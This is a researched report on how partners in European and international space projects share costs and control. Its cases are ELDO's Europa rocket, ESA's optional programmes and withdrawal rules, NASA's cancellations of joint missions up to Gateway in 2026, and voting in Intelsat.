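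British officials estimated that Britain could build a complete rocket and test satellite alone for £58 million. They expected a joint version to cost £70 million because the foreign stages would be more expensive, though they admitted having "no valid basis" for that part of the figure. Britain first proposed sharing the bill as CERN did, with nobody paying more than 25 per cent. France offered 15 per cent, the small countries objected to the expense and several stayed out. Britain ended up with a 38.79 per cent share, about £27 million, which was still less than half the cost of building the rocket and satellite alone.

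| Country | Part of Europa | Original share | Share from 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | First stage (Blue Streak) | 38.79% | 27% |
| France | Second stage (Coralie) | 23.93% | 25% |
| West Germany | Third stage (Astris) | 22.01% | 27% |
| Italy | Test satellite | 9.78% | 12% |
| Belgium and the Netherlands | Guidance station and radio links | 5.49% | 9% |
| Australia | Launch range at Woomera | In kind | In kind |

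Each government placed the contracts for its own part of the programme and supervised its own firms, while ELDO's secretariat could only coordinate them. The annual budget needed the support of members paying 85 per cent of it, so Britain, France and Germany could each block it alone. The members had promised only to discuss what to do if the cost went above £70 million.

In 1961 Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who had helped to found CERN, warned his government that ELDO's practice of assigning contracts by country in advance would lead to disputes when stages built in different countries did not fit together. At CERN, engineers from all the member states designed the machines together and firms competed for the contracts. Amaldi also wanted to keep ELDO from competing with Italy's own space programme for money, but his criticism of the management was sound.

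A dispute in 1965 showed how hard it was to change the design. France proposed abandoning the current rocket and moving straight to a more powerful one. A working group from the member states rejected this, and most of its members concluded that leaving out Coralie, the French stage, would be a better way to save money. That would have saved about $50 million and produced a rocket slightly better than a successful American one. The French members refused because their firms would have had no work for several years.

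### Britain bargains for a smaller share

ELDO kept its accounts in units worth one US dollar. The estimates rose as follows.

| Date | Expected cost or agreed ceiling |
|---|---|
| 1961 | $196 million |
| December 1965 | $335 million |
| July 1966 | $626 million, including an upgrade and a new launch base |
| May 1968 | $710–770 million for the 1966 programme |

Fred Mulley, Britain's aviation minister, told the other members of ELDO in April 1966 that Europa would be obsolete by the time it was ready and that American rockets would be cheaper. Britain had spent almost £100 million on its own stage, Blue Streak, including its payments to ELDO, and that stage now worked. Most of what Britain still owed would go towards the French and German stages. Charles de Gaulle's 1963 veto of British entry to the EEC had also removed the main political reason for paying so much.

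The other governments wanted to keep Britain in. They told it that the ELDO convention obliged members to finish any programme they had started, and the Dutch minister complained that Britain was threatening to leave just as its own stage of the rocket was complete. But they accepted that Britain's share of the costs was too high. In July 1966 they cut it to 27 per cent and capped ELDO's spending from 1967 onwards at $331 million. If ELDO spent the full amount, Britain would pay about $39 million less than under its old share.

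In return, Britain agreed to help pay for an upgrade that would let Europa launch communications satellites. The ministers also promised each country industrial work worth at least 80 per cent of its contribution, an early version of the fair-return rule that ESA later adopted.

### Failed launches and a final refusal

Blue Streak, the first stage, had mostly flown well, but the first two flights with a live second stage, the French Coralie, failed in 1967. Coralie's engines did not ignite in August, and it did not separate from Blue Streak in December. French investigators wanted to replace several of Coralie's main components, an approach a French delegate described as "surgery not medicine". A full redesign would have delayed the first test of the German third stage by at least a year, so ELDO decided to fly a slightly modified Coralie while French engineers redesigned it.

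By May 1968 an ELDO working group had found that only $22 million remained of a $107 million reserve for unexpected costs, and that the programme would probably exceed its ceiling by $84–144 million. Britain had announced in April that it would pay nothing above the ceiling. It saw no profitable use for the rocket and said that governments should support industrial projects with better commercial prospects.

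ELDO's secretariat then proposed an austerity plan that mainly cut Italy's satellite and Belgium's tracking work, and both countries asked for equivalent work elsewhere. France said it would continue only if every member, including Britain, helped to pay. In November 1968 the ministers settled on a smaller programme within the old spending ceiling. Britain promised to supply Blue Streak until at least 1976, provided this cost it nothing extra.

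Six European governments asked Britain to reconsider, according to Hansard (1968). *Outlook misty* (Smith, 1969) reported that Britain intended to leave ELDO as soon as it legally could, in 1971. Britain and Italy pulled out of the rocket project in 1969, and ELDO cancelled the first version, Europa I, a year later, according to the encyclopedia site daviddarling.info. France and Germany paid 90 per cent of the cost of Europa II, which flew once, in November 1971, and failed. ELDO then abandoned it for a new design.

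### How much damage did Britain do?

The direct financial damage was modest. The working group's middle estimate put the programme $124 million over its ceiling, and Britain's 27 per cent share of that was about $33 million. If the other members covered Britain's share in proportion to their own, each would pay 37 per cent more towards the overrun. France and Germany later funded Europa II without Britain, so a lack of British money cannot explain why that rocket failed.

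Britain's refusal did more harm indirectly than directly. It gave France and Italy a reason to attach conditions to their own payments, and the resulting austerity plan cut a test launch. It also left the other members dependent on Britain for the first stage when Britain no longer believed in the rocket.

But the engineering trouble began before Britain refused to pay more. Coralie had already failed twice by then, and France, which built it, was among the launcher's strongest supporters. Divided authority made the trouble harder to fix, because ELDO could neither order France to redesign the stage earlier nor drop it. The members gave the secretariat more power after 1966, but by then each country had built much of its own hardware. Europa would probably have failed even if Britain had paid its full share, though perhaps later. Britain was also partly responsible for the weak management,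 since it had drawn up the original plan with France.

### The bargain of 1973

In November 1968, a committee of officials under the Belgian J. Spaey proposed making participation in launcher programmes voluntary, so that Britain could stay in a European space organisation without paying for a rocket. This idea eventually settled the dispute, but the governments took almost five years to agree on the details.

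They reached a compromise in two package deals, which ESA's *A history of the European Space Agency* summarises. The first, in 1971, combined a compulsory science programme with optional work on practical uses such as communications. The second, in July 1973, put France in charge of the Ariane rocket, Germany in charge of Spacelab, a laboratory that would fly inside NASA's Space Shuttle, and Britain in charge of Marots, a communications satellite for ships. Each country paid the largest share of its own project and smaller shares of some of the others.

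In ELDO, Britain could reduce its spending on the rocket only by opposing every other member. After 1973 it could pay little towards Ariane and still lead a project it wanted. Each of the three countries leading a project also relied on contributions from the others, so a government that abandoned someone else's project risked losing support for its own.

Ariane was also better managed. ESA delegated management of the programme to a single body, the French space agency CNES, and the first launch succeeded in December 1979. Voluntary funding therefore explains only part of Ariane's success.

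### What ESA members must pay for

The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on the Establishment of a European Space Agency* (1981) bases each member's share of the cost of compulsory work on its average national income over three years, and caps that share at 25 per cent. Every five-year budget for this work needs a unanimous vote, so any member can limit it.

Optional programmes include all members "apart from those that formally declare themselves not interested in participating therein", so a government takes part unless it opts out within three months. Uradni list (2024), Slovenia's official gazette, printed the same wording nearly fifty years after the original. Contributions to these programmes are also based on national income by default, but the participants can agree on different shares, and in practice each state chooses how much to offer. States that opt out of a programme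 have no vote on matters that concern only that programme.

Annex V to the Convention makes fair return enforceable. ESA reviews each country's overall return coefficient every three years, and if it is below 0.8, the director general must propose a remedy. If the imbalance lasts another year, correcting it takes precedence over ESA's normal rules for awarding contracts.

### Leaving a programme that costs too much

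Under Annex III, once a programme's cumulative overrun exceeds 20 per cent of its agreed budget, "any participating State may withdraw from the programme". Below that level, no state may leave because of the cost, and increases due to inflation do not count towards the threshold. A state that leaves must still pay its share of spending that ESA has already authorised for the current phase, but it keeps the rights it acquired before withdrawing.

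Suppose a government takes a 10 per cent share of a €1,000 million satellite programme, expecting to pay €100 million. The estimate then rises to €1,150 million, a 15 per cent overrun, so the government must stay and expects to pay €115 million. A year later the estimate reaches €1,300 million, a 30 per cent overrun, and the government may leave.

By then ESA has authorised €600 million of spending, of which the government owes €60 million whether it stays or leaves. Staying would cost it another €70 million. If it leaves, the other participants must cover that €70 million, and a participant with a 20 per cent share pays about €16 million more.

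Participants can make leaving more expensive by agreeing unanimously at the start that anyone who leaves must pay their full original share. The government in the example would then owe €100 million, and leaving would save it only €30 million. Fair return also deters leaving, because the government's firms would normally expect contracts worth most of the €70 million.

Under these rules Britain could have left Europa by the end of 1965, when the estimate was 71 per cent above the original budget. It might have had to stay in 1968 if the $626 million ceiling agreed in 1966 had counted as a new budget, because the working group's middle estimate of $750 million was only 19.8 per cent above that ceiling.

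Governments can also limit their financial risk without leaving a programme. ESA (2022) recorded the maximum that participating states were willing to pay towards cost overruns in a programme supporting the Ariane 5 rocket.

Member states have been able to leave ESA since 1986, but doing so means leaving every programme at once. A departing state must pay its share of existing commitments and compensate ESA for any property lost on its territory, unless they agree that ESA can keep using that property. A government that dislikes one project can usually save money more easily by staying in ESA and declining to join the next phase.

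### What governments chose in November 2025

Ministers met in Bremen in November 2025 to decide what to fund over the next three years. ESA (2025) put the total at €22.3 billion, 17 per cent more than in 2022 after inflation. The compulsory science budget will grow by 3.5 per cent a year above inflation. Payload's *ESA secures record funding levels at 2025 council of ministers* (2025) reported that 24 of 27 countries raised their contributions. Spain doubled its pledge from €920 million to €1.85 billion, while Britain and Sweden were among the three countries that did not increase theirs.

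The total almost exactly matched the director general's request, but the governments spread it unevenly. The figures below come from ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025), which uses older prices for some programmes.

| Programme | Target | Pledged | Largest contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and robotic exploration | €3,773m | €2,976m | Germany, 30% |
| Support for Ariane 6 launches | €1,024m | €1,021m | France, 53% |
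| New engine for the Vega rocket | €262m | €161m | Italy, 87% |
| European Launcher Challenge | €902m | €902m | Germany, 40% |
| ESCA+, an Earth observation project | €325m | €325m | Spain, 100% |
| InCubed, commercial Earth observation | €60m | €93m | France, 19% |
| Early studies for communications | €40m | €20m | Britain, 20% |

The large countries still tend to fund the projects their own industries lead. Britain pledged nothing to the Ariane 6 support programme, much as it had refused to keep paying for Europa. It did provide almost half the money assigned to Vigil, a spacecraft that will monitor solar storms.

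Britain also withdrew €78 million, at 2019 prices, from TRUTHS, a climate satellite it had led, and moved the money to other Earth observation programmes. Its €90 million pledge to FutureEO, ESA's main Earth science programme, included €83.5 million transferred in this way, so only €6.5 million was new money. A member can therefore abandon much of a project without reducing its total contribution, and the withdrawal will not show in the annual totals.

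ESA's exploration programme fell €797 million short of its funding target. European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25* (2025) identified the programme and Britain's contribution as the most heavily reduced. Some governments may have been waiting for clearer plans from NASA, since ESA planned another ministerial meeting before 2028 to adjust to changes in international cooperation.

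### Criticisms of optional funding and fair return

Optional funding allows free-riding. A country that pays nothing towards Ariane still benefits if Europe has its own launcher, and the Convention gives all members free use of inventions that ESA owns. But ESA favours firms from participating countries when it awards contracts, and only states that helped fund a programme are entitled to buy its products. These rules remove much of the advantage of not paying for a government that mainly wants work for its industry, but have less effect on one that only wants access to space.

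Fair return also tends to fragment industry. In the European Launcher Challenge, France gave all of its €179 million to the French rocket Maia, Spain gave all of its €169 million to the Spanish rocket Miura, and Germany put 98 per cent of its €363 million into two German rockets. Europe is paying for several small launchers that will compete for a limited number of customers. Supporters can answer that competition may produce a cheaper rocket, and that these governments would probably not have paid for one another's firms. The second argument is more convincing, because companies that depend on their home governments may survive even if their rockets are expensive.

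Fair return can also raise prices, since ESA may have to pass over the cheapest bidder to spread contracts by country. But European rockets have been expensive for other reasons too. In 1968, several years before ESA's rules existed, European governments accepted that their launchers cost more than twice as much to produce as American ones. The United States used many more rockets each year, which probably explains a good part of the difference.

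The members disagreed about who should pay the difference in price between the European rocket and American ones. Most wanted satellite programmes to pay up to 50 per cent above the American price, with the countries funding the launcher covering the rest. Britain objected to using the European rocket at all if its price threatened a satellite's viability. ESA's Convention requires the agency to prefer its own launchers unless they are at an "unreasonable disadvantage" in cost, reliability or suitability, but does not specify a price margin.

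The system probably works least well for needs that every member shares but no country particularly wants to lead. In 2025, early communications studies received half of their target and a programme for electronic components received 71 per cent, while InCubed, which helps companies develop commercial products, received one and a half times its target. ESA can at least learn from a shortfall which projects its members value less, and it can shrink a programme or keep subscriptions open for longer. Moving more of this work into the compulsory budget would spread the cost, but members must agree unanimously on the size of that budget, so one government could still block the increase.

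## What can partners do when the dominant member cancels? NASA and its partners

NASA can usually leave a joint project whenever its budget or plans change, whereas a state that joins an ESA programme can leave over cost only if the cost rises by more than a fifth. Since 1981, NASA has dropped its part of at least four large projects with ESA. The latest was Gateway, a planned space station in lunar orbit, which NASA halted on 24 March 2026 when its partners were already building parts of it.

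No partner has found a reliable way to stop NASA from cancelling, but partners can limit what they lose. Collecting payment early and building hardware that is still useful without NASA have helped most. Binding agreements have helped less, and building a replacement for NASA's part costs more than most partners can afford.

### Why NASA's promises last only a year

The US government can spend only what Congress appropriates, and Congress usually funds NASA one year at a time. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit more than Congress has appropriated. NASA's agreements therefore normally make its obligations depend on whether funds are available. The 1998 agreement on the International Space Station applies this condition to every partner and calls for each to make its "best efforts" to obtain the money.

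ESA's members pledge money for about three years at a time, but their firms may need most of a decade to build a module. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that the White House or Congress would drop a project, a partner that needed NASA for ten years would have about a 40 per cent chance of losing its support (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

NASA can also cancel a joint project for reasons other than its yearly budget. In 2025, the White House proposed ending Gateway, but Congress approved $2.6 billion for it, according to Payload's *With Artemis Changes, Europe is Left Holding the Bag*. NASA still halted the station the following year because its goals had changed.

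### Half of a solar mission

In 1979 NASA and ESA agreed to send two spacecraft over opposite poles of the Sun. Each agency would build one, and NASA would launch both. In February 1981 the new Reagan administration cut NASA's budget, and NASA dropped its spacecraft without consulting ESA. ESA protested and suggested that NASA fly a copy of the European spacecraft for about $40 million, but NASA declined.

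ESA had chosen this mission over purely European ones and could not complete it alone. It needed a NASA launch, NASA's tracking antennas and an American plutonium power source. NASA still provided all three, so ESA carried on with a single spacecraft, later named Ulysses. It left Earth in 1990, seven years later than first planned, and worked until 2009. The mission succeeded, but scientists lost the instruments on the American spacecraft and the chance to observe both poles at once.

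### A station that kept changing

The solar mission was based on a memorandum between two agencies. That experience was one reason European governments wanted a firmer commitment when Ronald Reagan invited allies to join a space station project in 1984. The United States, Canada, Japan and nine European states signed an intergovernmental agreement in 1988.

NASA still redesigned the station several times to save money, and its partners had to adapt laboratories planned around earlier versions. In June 1993 the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling the station. In 2001, after another cost overrun, the United States dropped the living quarters and the escape craft that would have allowed a crew of more than three. As a result, until 2009 the partners had fewer astronauts to run their experiments than they had expected.

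The agreement may have helped save the station as a whole, since cancelling the station would have broken a promise to allied governments. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, which had no foreign partners. But the agreement gave the station's partners little control over what kind of station they got.

### Two withdrawals from Mars

In 2009 NASA and ESA agreed to explore Mars together. NASA was to supply two rockets and the rover's landing system for ESA's ExoMars programme. In February 2012 the Obama administration proposed cutting NASA's planetary science budget by about a fifth, to $1.2 billion, and NASA pulled out. By then ESA's members had pledged about €850 million.

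ESA turned to Russia as its new partner. Russia agreed to provide the rockets and a landing platform in return for a place on the mission for its scientists' instruments. An orbiter reached Mars in 2016, but the rover had not yet launched when ESA ended the cooperation after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. NASA has since returned to the project and promised a launcher for the rover, now called Rosalind Franklin. ESA plans to launch the rover in 2028.

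NASA's second withdrawal was from Mars Sample Return. NASA's Perseverance rover was collecting rocks, and the agency was to build the craft that would lift them off the planet. ESA was to build the orbiter that would bring them to Earth. The cost estimate rose to as much as $11 billion, and the expected return slipped by a decade to 2040, according to Aerospace America. In January 2026 the congressional committees that write NASA's budget rejected most of the White House's proposed cuts but agreed not to fund the existing plan. The cost and delay gave NASA's side a reasonable case for stopping.

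Daniel Neuenschwander, ESA's director of exploration, accepted the decision. Payload's *ESA outlines a busy year ahead* quotes him saying Europe "cannot afford, on its own, a full Mars sample return mission". He already had another use for the orbiter. *Europe passes record-breaking space budget while NASA hit with deep cuts* describes ZefERO, a mission planned for 2032 that would study Mars from orbit and relay signals from rovers. ESA could save its investment because an orbiter is useful at Mars even without samples to collect.

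### Gateway stops with the modules in production

ESA was building several parts of Gateway and also supplied the service module for Orion, the capsule that carries NASA's crews to the Moon under the Artemis programme. In return, the United States had agreed to fly three European astronauts to Gateway, according to *ESA Member States Pledge Record Level of Funding* (2025).

On 24 March 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, announced that the agency would pause Gateway "in its current form" and concentrate on a base on the Moon's surface. Airbus, which was supplying the Orion module and power equipment for Gateway, formally learned of the decision during his presentation. The space agencies of Europe, Japan and Canada heard at the same time as the public, according to The Space Review's *After Gateway* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Repurposing NASA’s Gateway partnerships in the face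 of ‘Ignition’* (2026) noted that NASA has a "no surprises" policy towards its partners.

| Part of Gateway | Supplier | Position in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I-Hab, living quarters | ESA, with Japanese life support | In production in Turin, no confirmed destination |
| Lunar View, for cargo and refuelling | ESA | No confirmed destination |
| Lunar Link, for communications | ESA | No confirmed destination |
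| Canadarm3, a robotic arm | Canada | In advanced development, no confirmed destination |
| Airlock | United Arab Emirates | Supplier pledged to support NASA's new plan |
| Power and propulsion module | NASA | NASA plans to use it on a flight to Mars in 2028 |

NASA's own part had the clearest new use. The Space Review puts the partners' investment in stranded hardware at up to $3–4 billion.

Isaacman said the pause should not surprise anyone, and the White House had proposed it a year earlier. NASA made the change because the government wanted Americans living on the Moon's surface and was worried about China's progress. A station in orbit would have diverted money from the surface effort. NASA offered to reuse suitable equipment and to find a place for its partners in the new base.

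Sources disagree about how much the partners can reuse. According to The Space Review, I-Hab could become a surface habitat with very little redesign. Payload reports that some elements designed to float freely in orbit cannot be reused at the base. Payload's account seems more realistic, because a module on the surface has to survive a landing and bear its own weight. Some smaller parts are more likely to be reused. Redwire thinks the docking mechanism it is making for I-Hab could be used in Earth orbit.

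ESA spent the spring consulting its members. In June it decided to continue its work on Gateway hardware, Lenta.ru's *Европа продолжит создание отменной США окололунной станции Gateway* (2026) reported. That month its director general, Josef Aschbacher, asked whether Europeans were pilots or "merely passengers", as quoted in Jones's *ESA chief calls for greater European space autonomy* (2026). In September the member states endorsed a mix of international cooperation and "targeted autonomy" on the Moon, according to ESA's *A call to boost European space exploration* (2026).

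### Collecting payment early

Partners often pay NASA in kind. ESA, for example, covered its share of the space station's common running costs by flying cargo there and later by building Orion's first service module. Such barter suits both sides as long as NASA would otherwise have to buy the same thing.

A barter agreement can also survive a cancellation. Japan was building a centrifuge module for NASA in exchange for the launch of its own laboratory, Kibo. NASA cancelled the centrifuge in 2005 but still launched Kibo.

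Canada did well out of Gateway because it received part of what it was owed early. It had promised the station a robotic arm in return for two flights, and the first took a Canadian around the Moon in April 2026, days after NASA halted Gateway. Europe's three flights were to the station itself, so ESA lost both the project and its astronauts' destination.

ESA has kept some access to Artemis. In November 2025 it said its first Artemis flight would go to a German, followed by astronauts from France and Italy, SpaceDaily reported. In June 2026 NASA instead chose an Italian, Luca Parmitano, for Artemis III, a flight to test lunar landing, according to Euronews' *Artemis III* (2026). ESA now also wants its astronauts to reach the lunar surface, but it must renegotiate those flights.

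### Hardware NASA cannot do without

Orion cannot fly without the European service module. *La Agencia Espacial Europea quiere poner en marcha un ambicioso plan* (Wicho, 2026) reports that ESA hopes this dependence will help it obtain flights to the surface. Canada was in a similar position on the space station because assembly depended on the Canadian robotic arm, which survived every redesign.

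This protection lasts only as long as the project does. Canadarm3 was important to Gateway, but that did not protect it once NASA no longer wanted Gateway. Orion is not entirely safe either. In 2025 the White House proposed retiring it after Artemis III, and ESA has considered turning its service module into a space tug so that the technology would still have a use.

ESA would also find it hard to carry out a threat to withhold the modules, because doing so would ground the missions its own astronauts want to join and give NASA a good reason to switch to another capsule. The modules are probably more useful for getting better terms in a new agreement than for punishing NASA over an old one.

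### Would a stronger agreement help?

The Space Review argues that the partners should stop relying on memoranda with NASA. It proposes a lunar base run by Europe, Japan, India, Canada, South Korea and Australia under a binding agreement, with one vote for each member. The partners would receive credit for the Gateway hardware they had already built.

Leaving the United States out would end the dependence on Congress, but the partners would still have to pay for the project. The Space Review estimates the cost at $20–30 billion up to the first crewed operations. Even if the partners could reuse all $3–4 billion of stranded hardware, they would still need at least $16 billion, so the claim that ESA is "not being asked to spend more money" is hard to accept. The proposal also gives every member an equal vote, and governments paying several times as much as others might not agree to that.

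The Atlantic Council makes more modest recommendations. It wants NASA to publish a timetable for the base, give its partners defined roles and involve them before it awards the main contracts. These steps would have reduced the surprise in March 2026 by warning the partners earlier that they would lose Gateway, but they would not have kept it going.

### Europe considers its own crew vehicle

A partner would be best protected by having its own version of what NASA contributes, but this is also the most expensive defence. Europe has never launched astronauts itself. It began developing a spaceplane called Hermes but cancelled it in 1992. In October 2026, the French astronaut Sophie Adenot came back in an American capsule after nearly eight months on the space station.

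ESA's ministers are due to discuss an alternative in Rome on 15 December 2026. In Bremen, they provided for this interim meeting to "endorse, adjust or redirect" their exploration plans, according to a resolution quoted in ESA's *CM25 press conference slides*.

ESA will ask its member states to move €260 million from existing programmes to new exploration projects. American decisions have left the money unspent in three programmes, according to Parsonson (2026), in *ESA to Redirect €260M From Existing Programmes to Fund New Exploration Projects*. Wicho identifies these as Gateway, Mars Sample Return and the Rosalind Franklin rover, for which ESA no longer expects to buy a launcher because NASA has promised one. Some of the money for reducing ESA's dependence on NASA is therefore available only if NASA provides that launcher.

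GeekRadar's *What ESA’s proposed €100 million would buy for European crewed spaceflight* (2026) reports that about €100 million would pay for studies of a crew vehicle and early work on its technology. The plan also includes work on lunar exploration. Ministers would not decide on the full crew programme until 2028, and the first launch would come in 2036 at the earliest. News.at's *Europas Raumfahrt hofft auf „Go“ für eigene Astronautenmission 2036* (2026) puts the cost at about €9 billion, while Euronews' *Can Europe go it alone in space?* (2026) puts it at €10 billion.

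Buying seats from other countries over the same decade would cost about €5 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *The engineering behind Europe’s push for independent human spaceflight* (2026). Independence would probably cost more than twice as much, because ESA would have to keep buying seats until the European vehicle was ready at the end of the decade. If it bought as many as planned, it would spend about €15 billion in all.

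The argument for paying so much for a European vehicle is that Europe may not be able to buy a seat when it needs one. ESA officials told journalists they were unsure about future prices and whether their partners would take Europeans at all. The vehicle would also need a destination, since the space station is due to retire around 2030. ESA has commissioned studies of a European-led station and signed a letter of intent with Starlab, a planned commercial one.

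### Italy makes its own deal

While ESA was preparing for Rome, Italy was dealing with NASA directly. On 15 September 2026 Isaacman told a conference that Italy was committing more than $5 billion to a habitat for the Moon base and that two Italians would reach the surface in return. Parsonson (2026) reports in *Italy to Spend Over $5 Billion to Send Two Astronauts* that he called it a "good deal". Thales Alenia Space is developing the habitat under a contract with the Italian Space Agency.

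The deal may be good for Italy too. Its industry gets a leading role, and its astronauts get two flights of a kind ESA is still trying to secure. But it weakens ESA's position, because a habitat was one of the main things ESA could have offered. Isaacman expects the Italian module to be the first proper habitat on the surface, which gives NASA less reason to pay for a European one.

An invented example shows why a partner might make a separate offer anyway. Suppose Europe could get six flights to the surface by offering NASA a habitat and Orion service modules only as a package, and Italy might expect one of the six. If Italy offers the habitat alone, it gets two flights, and the other Europeans can get only two for the service modules. Italy then has twice as many flights as it expected, although Europe as a whole has two fewer.

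Other partners face the same temptation to settle early. In May 2025 Japan said it was willing to align its contributions with NASA's preferences, and the Emirati space centre quickly backed the new plan in 2026. Canada and ESA were more cautious. Each partner that settles early supplies part of the base, which leaves the others with less to offer.

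## How did Intelsat share control with a dominant member, and why did it end?

Intelsat, the satellite communications consortium, gave its members votes, whereas NASA's partners have had little say in what NASA cancels. For the first nine years, one American company held more than half of Intelsat's votes. America's allies accepted this in 1964 because only the United States could supply the satellites and rockets, and because it promised to renegotiate. From 1973, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on Intelsat's board.

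Intelsat was supposed to be the world's only commercial communications satellite system, but its members set up others without leaving. In the 1980s, the United States began to support private American rivals. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

### A company with 61 per cent of the votes

Governments signed one agreement, and each then either signed a second or named a telecommunications body to do so. The United States named the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company set up under a 1962 law. Both agreements are in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member's quota set its share of the costs, ownership and votes.

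| Member | Quota | Share of the expected $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Comsat) | 61.0% | $122.0m |
| Britain | 8.4% | $16.8m |
| France | 6.1% | $12.2m |
| West Germany | 6.1% | $12.2m |
| Canada | 3.75% | $7.5m |
| Australia | 2.75% | $5.5m |
| Japan | 2.0% | $4.0m |
| Twelve other European states | 9.9% | $19.8m |

The quotas reflected expected telephone traffic, which suited the United States. Countries that joined later could take up to 17 per cent between them, and everyone else's quota would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall no lower than about 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83).

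Comsat could outvote all the other members on ordinary matters. On fourteen important ones, such as budgets, large contracts and launches, it also needed the support of members with 12.5 per cent of the votes. Under the original quotas, Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European member had to agree. But if the members could not settle certain decisions about the first satellites within 60 days, the requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent, which those three could supply, so a united Europe could delay those decisions but not block them.

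Comsat also managed the system. It recommended the type of satellite, prepared the budgets and chose the contractors, then voted on its own proposals. The other members had some control over Comsat's fee, which was one of the fourteen matters. *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (Pelton, 2025) describes an early dispute from Pelton's time at Comsat. NASA wanted a satellite that could reach its ships in the Atlantic and offered to pay for it. The Swiss representative objected that this would delay a much larger satellite that more European countries could use. A Comsat vice-president chaired the committee, and NASA got its satellite.

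Most Intelsat decisions were unanimous, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Unanimity may show real agreement, but members also had little reason to vote against decisions they could not block.

Intelsat protected its smaller members' money better than their influence. No member had to contribute to costs above the first $200 million. If one declined, others could cover its share and take over some of its quota. A member could also leave on three months' notice if it paid what it owed and its share of existing contracts. Britain had neither of these protections under the Concorde treaty.

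### Why the allies accepted

European governments had no comparable system to turn to. The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) estimated that Europe was at least several years from launching a communications satellite and many years from competing with the American system. Forethought reports that the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology.

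Comsat preferred to deal with countries separately, but the Europeans replied that they were "determined to negotiate in common", according to the published notes to Chayes's *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*. They obtained a promise of new terms. Intelsat's committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference. American officials had expected to make this concession in return for Comsat's role as manager. They also thought their bargaining power might never be greater than in the system's early years.

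Members could also use inventions made under new Intelsat contracts without paying royalties. Intelsat applied a weak form of fair return. If bids were equal on price, quality and delivery, it would try to spread the work in proportion to quotas, but a better bid would win regardless of nationality.

The United States also made it harder to build a rival. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (1965), as revised in 1967, allowed officials to refuse satellite technology and launches for any system that conflicted with the single global one. A dissatisfied member could easily leave Intelsat but would have had no obvious way to launch a satellite.

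### Why the United States shared control

The United States could have built the system alone. Comsat had raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before the other countries signed. Forethought attributes the decision to share control mainly to the Cold War. Washington wanted a quick success in space and wanted newly independent countries to use an American-led network. It expected the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system for the profitable routes between rich countries and neglect the rest.

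A satellite link requires a ground station at each end, so foreign governments had to build stations or let American firms build them. This gave those governments some influence before they had any votes. In early 1964 the Pentagon hoped to use about half the capacity of the planned satellites. According to State Department records, Sweden and Austria reportedly refused to join on those terms, and some of President Johnson's advisers warned that the plan would damage the system's peaceful image. The United States later set up a separate military system.

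Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

### Renegotiating the American majority

In October 1967 the United States proposed tying each member's share to its use of the satellites and requiring a two-thirds majority for important decisions. Comsat would remain the manager, at least for the time being. Doyle and Miller (1968), in *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a set of American briefing papers, expected the United States to keep more than a third of the votes for at least three to five years, which would have given it a veto under the two-thirds rule. American officials also offered to limit any member to half the votes.

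The Europeans answered in October 1968 that no country, nor any two or three of the largest together, should be able to impose or block a decision. Doyle and Miller concluded that the United States could not get a permanent veto. They suggested trading it for something useful, such as a guaranteed period with Comsat as manager.

Comsat's majority did not help it much in these talks, because governments were writing a new treaty and needed broad agreement. Doyle and Miller advised giving each government one vote at the conference, because the partners would resent any proposal for weighted voting. Abbott Washburn, who took part for the United States, told the COMSAT History Project that the members, by then about 69, wanted an international organisation, not one dominated by the Americans.

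The first conference met in Washington in February and March 1969 and set up a committee to reduce the number of competing proposals. At the second, a year later, Japan and Australia offered a compromise, and a working group spent the rest of 1970 turning it into a draft. The final conference opened in April 1971 and agreed the text in May. The agreement took effect in February 1973, once two-thirds of the members had signed. The 1964 terms remained in force until then, so Comsat kept its majority three years longer than the governments had planned.

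| Stage | American share of investment | American share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| August 1964 | 61% | 61% |
| 1964 to 1973, as others joined | Falling, but at least about 50.6% | Same as investment |
| US proposals, 1967–68 | Based on use, expected to exceed a third | At most 50% |
| From February 1973 | Based on use, with no fixed figure | At most 40% |

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) gave the Europeans almost exactly what they had asked for. A new board of about twenty or more governors ran the system, with votes based on use. A proposal passed if it had the support of at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or of all but three governors, whatever their votes. With 40 per cent of the votes, the American governor could block a two-thirds majority alone but needed three allies to block the second route.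 Each member state also had one vote in an assembly.

Comsat received a contract to run the satellites under the board's direction for six more years, until February 1979. The United States lost its veto but kept Comsat in charge of daily operations for a fixed period, much as Doyle and Miller had suggested.

### How to build a rival and remain a member

The new agreement still aimed at a single global system, but Article XIV allowed members to set up separate systems. A member planning domestic satellites had to consult the board about technical interference. Satellites for international public services, such as telephone calls, also had to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, which the agreement did not define. The assembly had six months to give its opinion, but it could only make recommendations.

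American control of launches was the real restraint on regional systems. In October 1970 the United States offered to launch European regional satellites unless Intelsat formally found against them. It hoped that Europe would then give up its own rocket and help pay for NASA's next programme. Comsat objected. Johnson (1971), in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, then proposed a stricter reading, under which the United States would guarantee a launch only if two-thirds of the assembly had approved the regional system.

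If 90 countries voted, opponents would have needed 60 votes for a formal finding against the satellite. Under the stricter reading, 31 opponents would have been enough to deny it a guaranteed launch. Johnson saw only a remote chance that any system would win two-thirds of the vote if the United States claimed the system would harm Intelsat.

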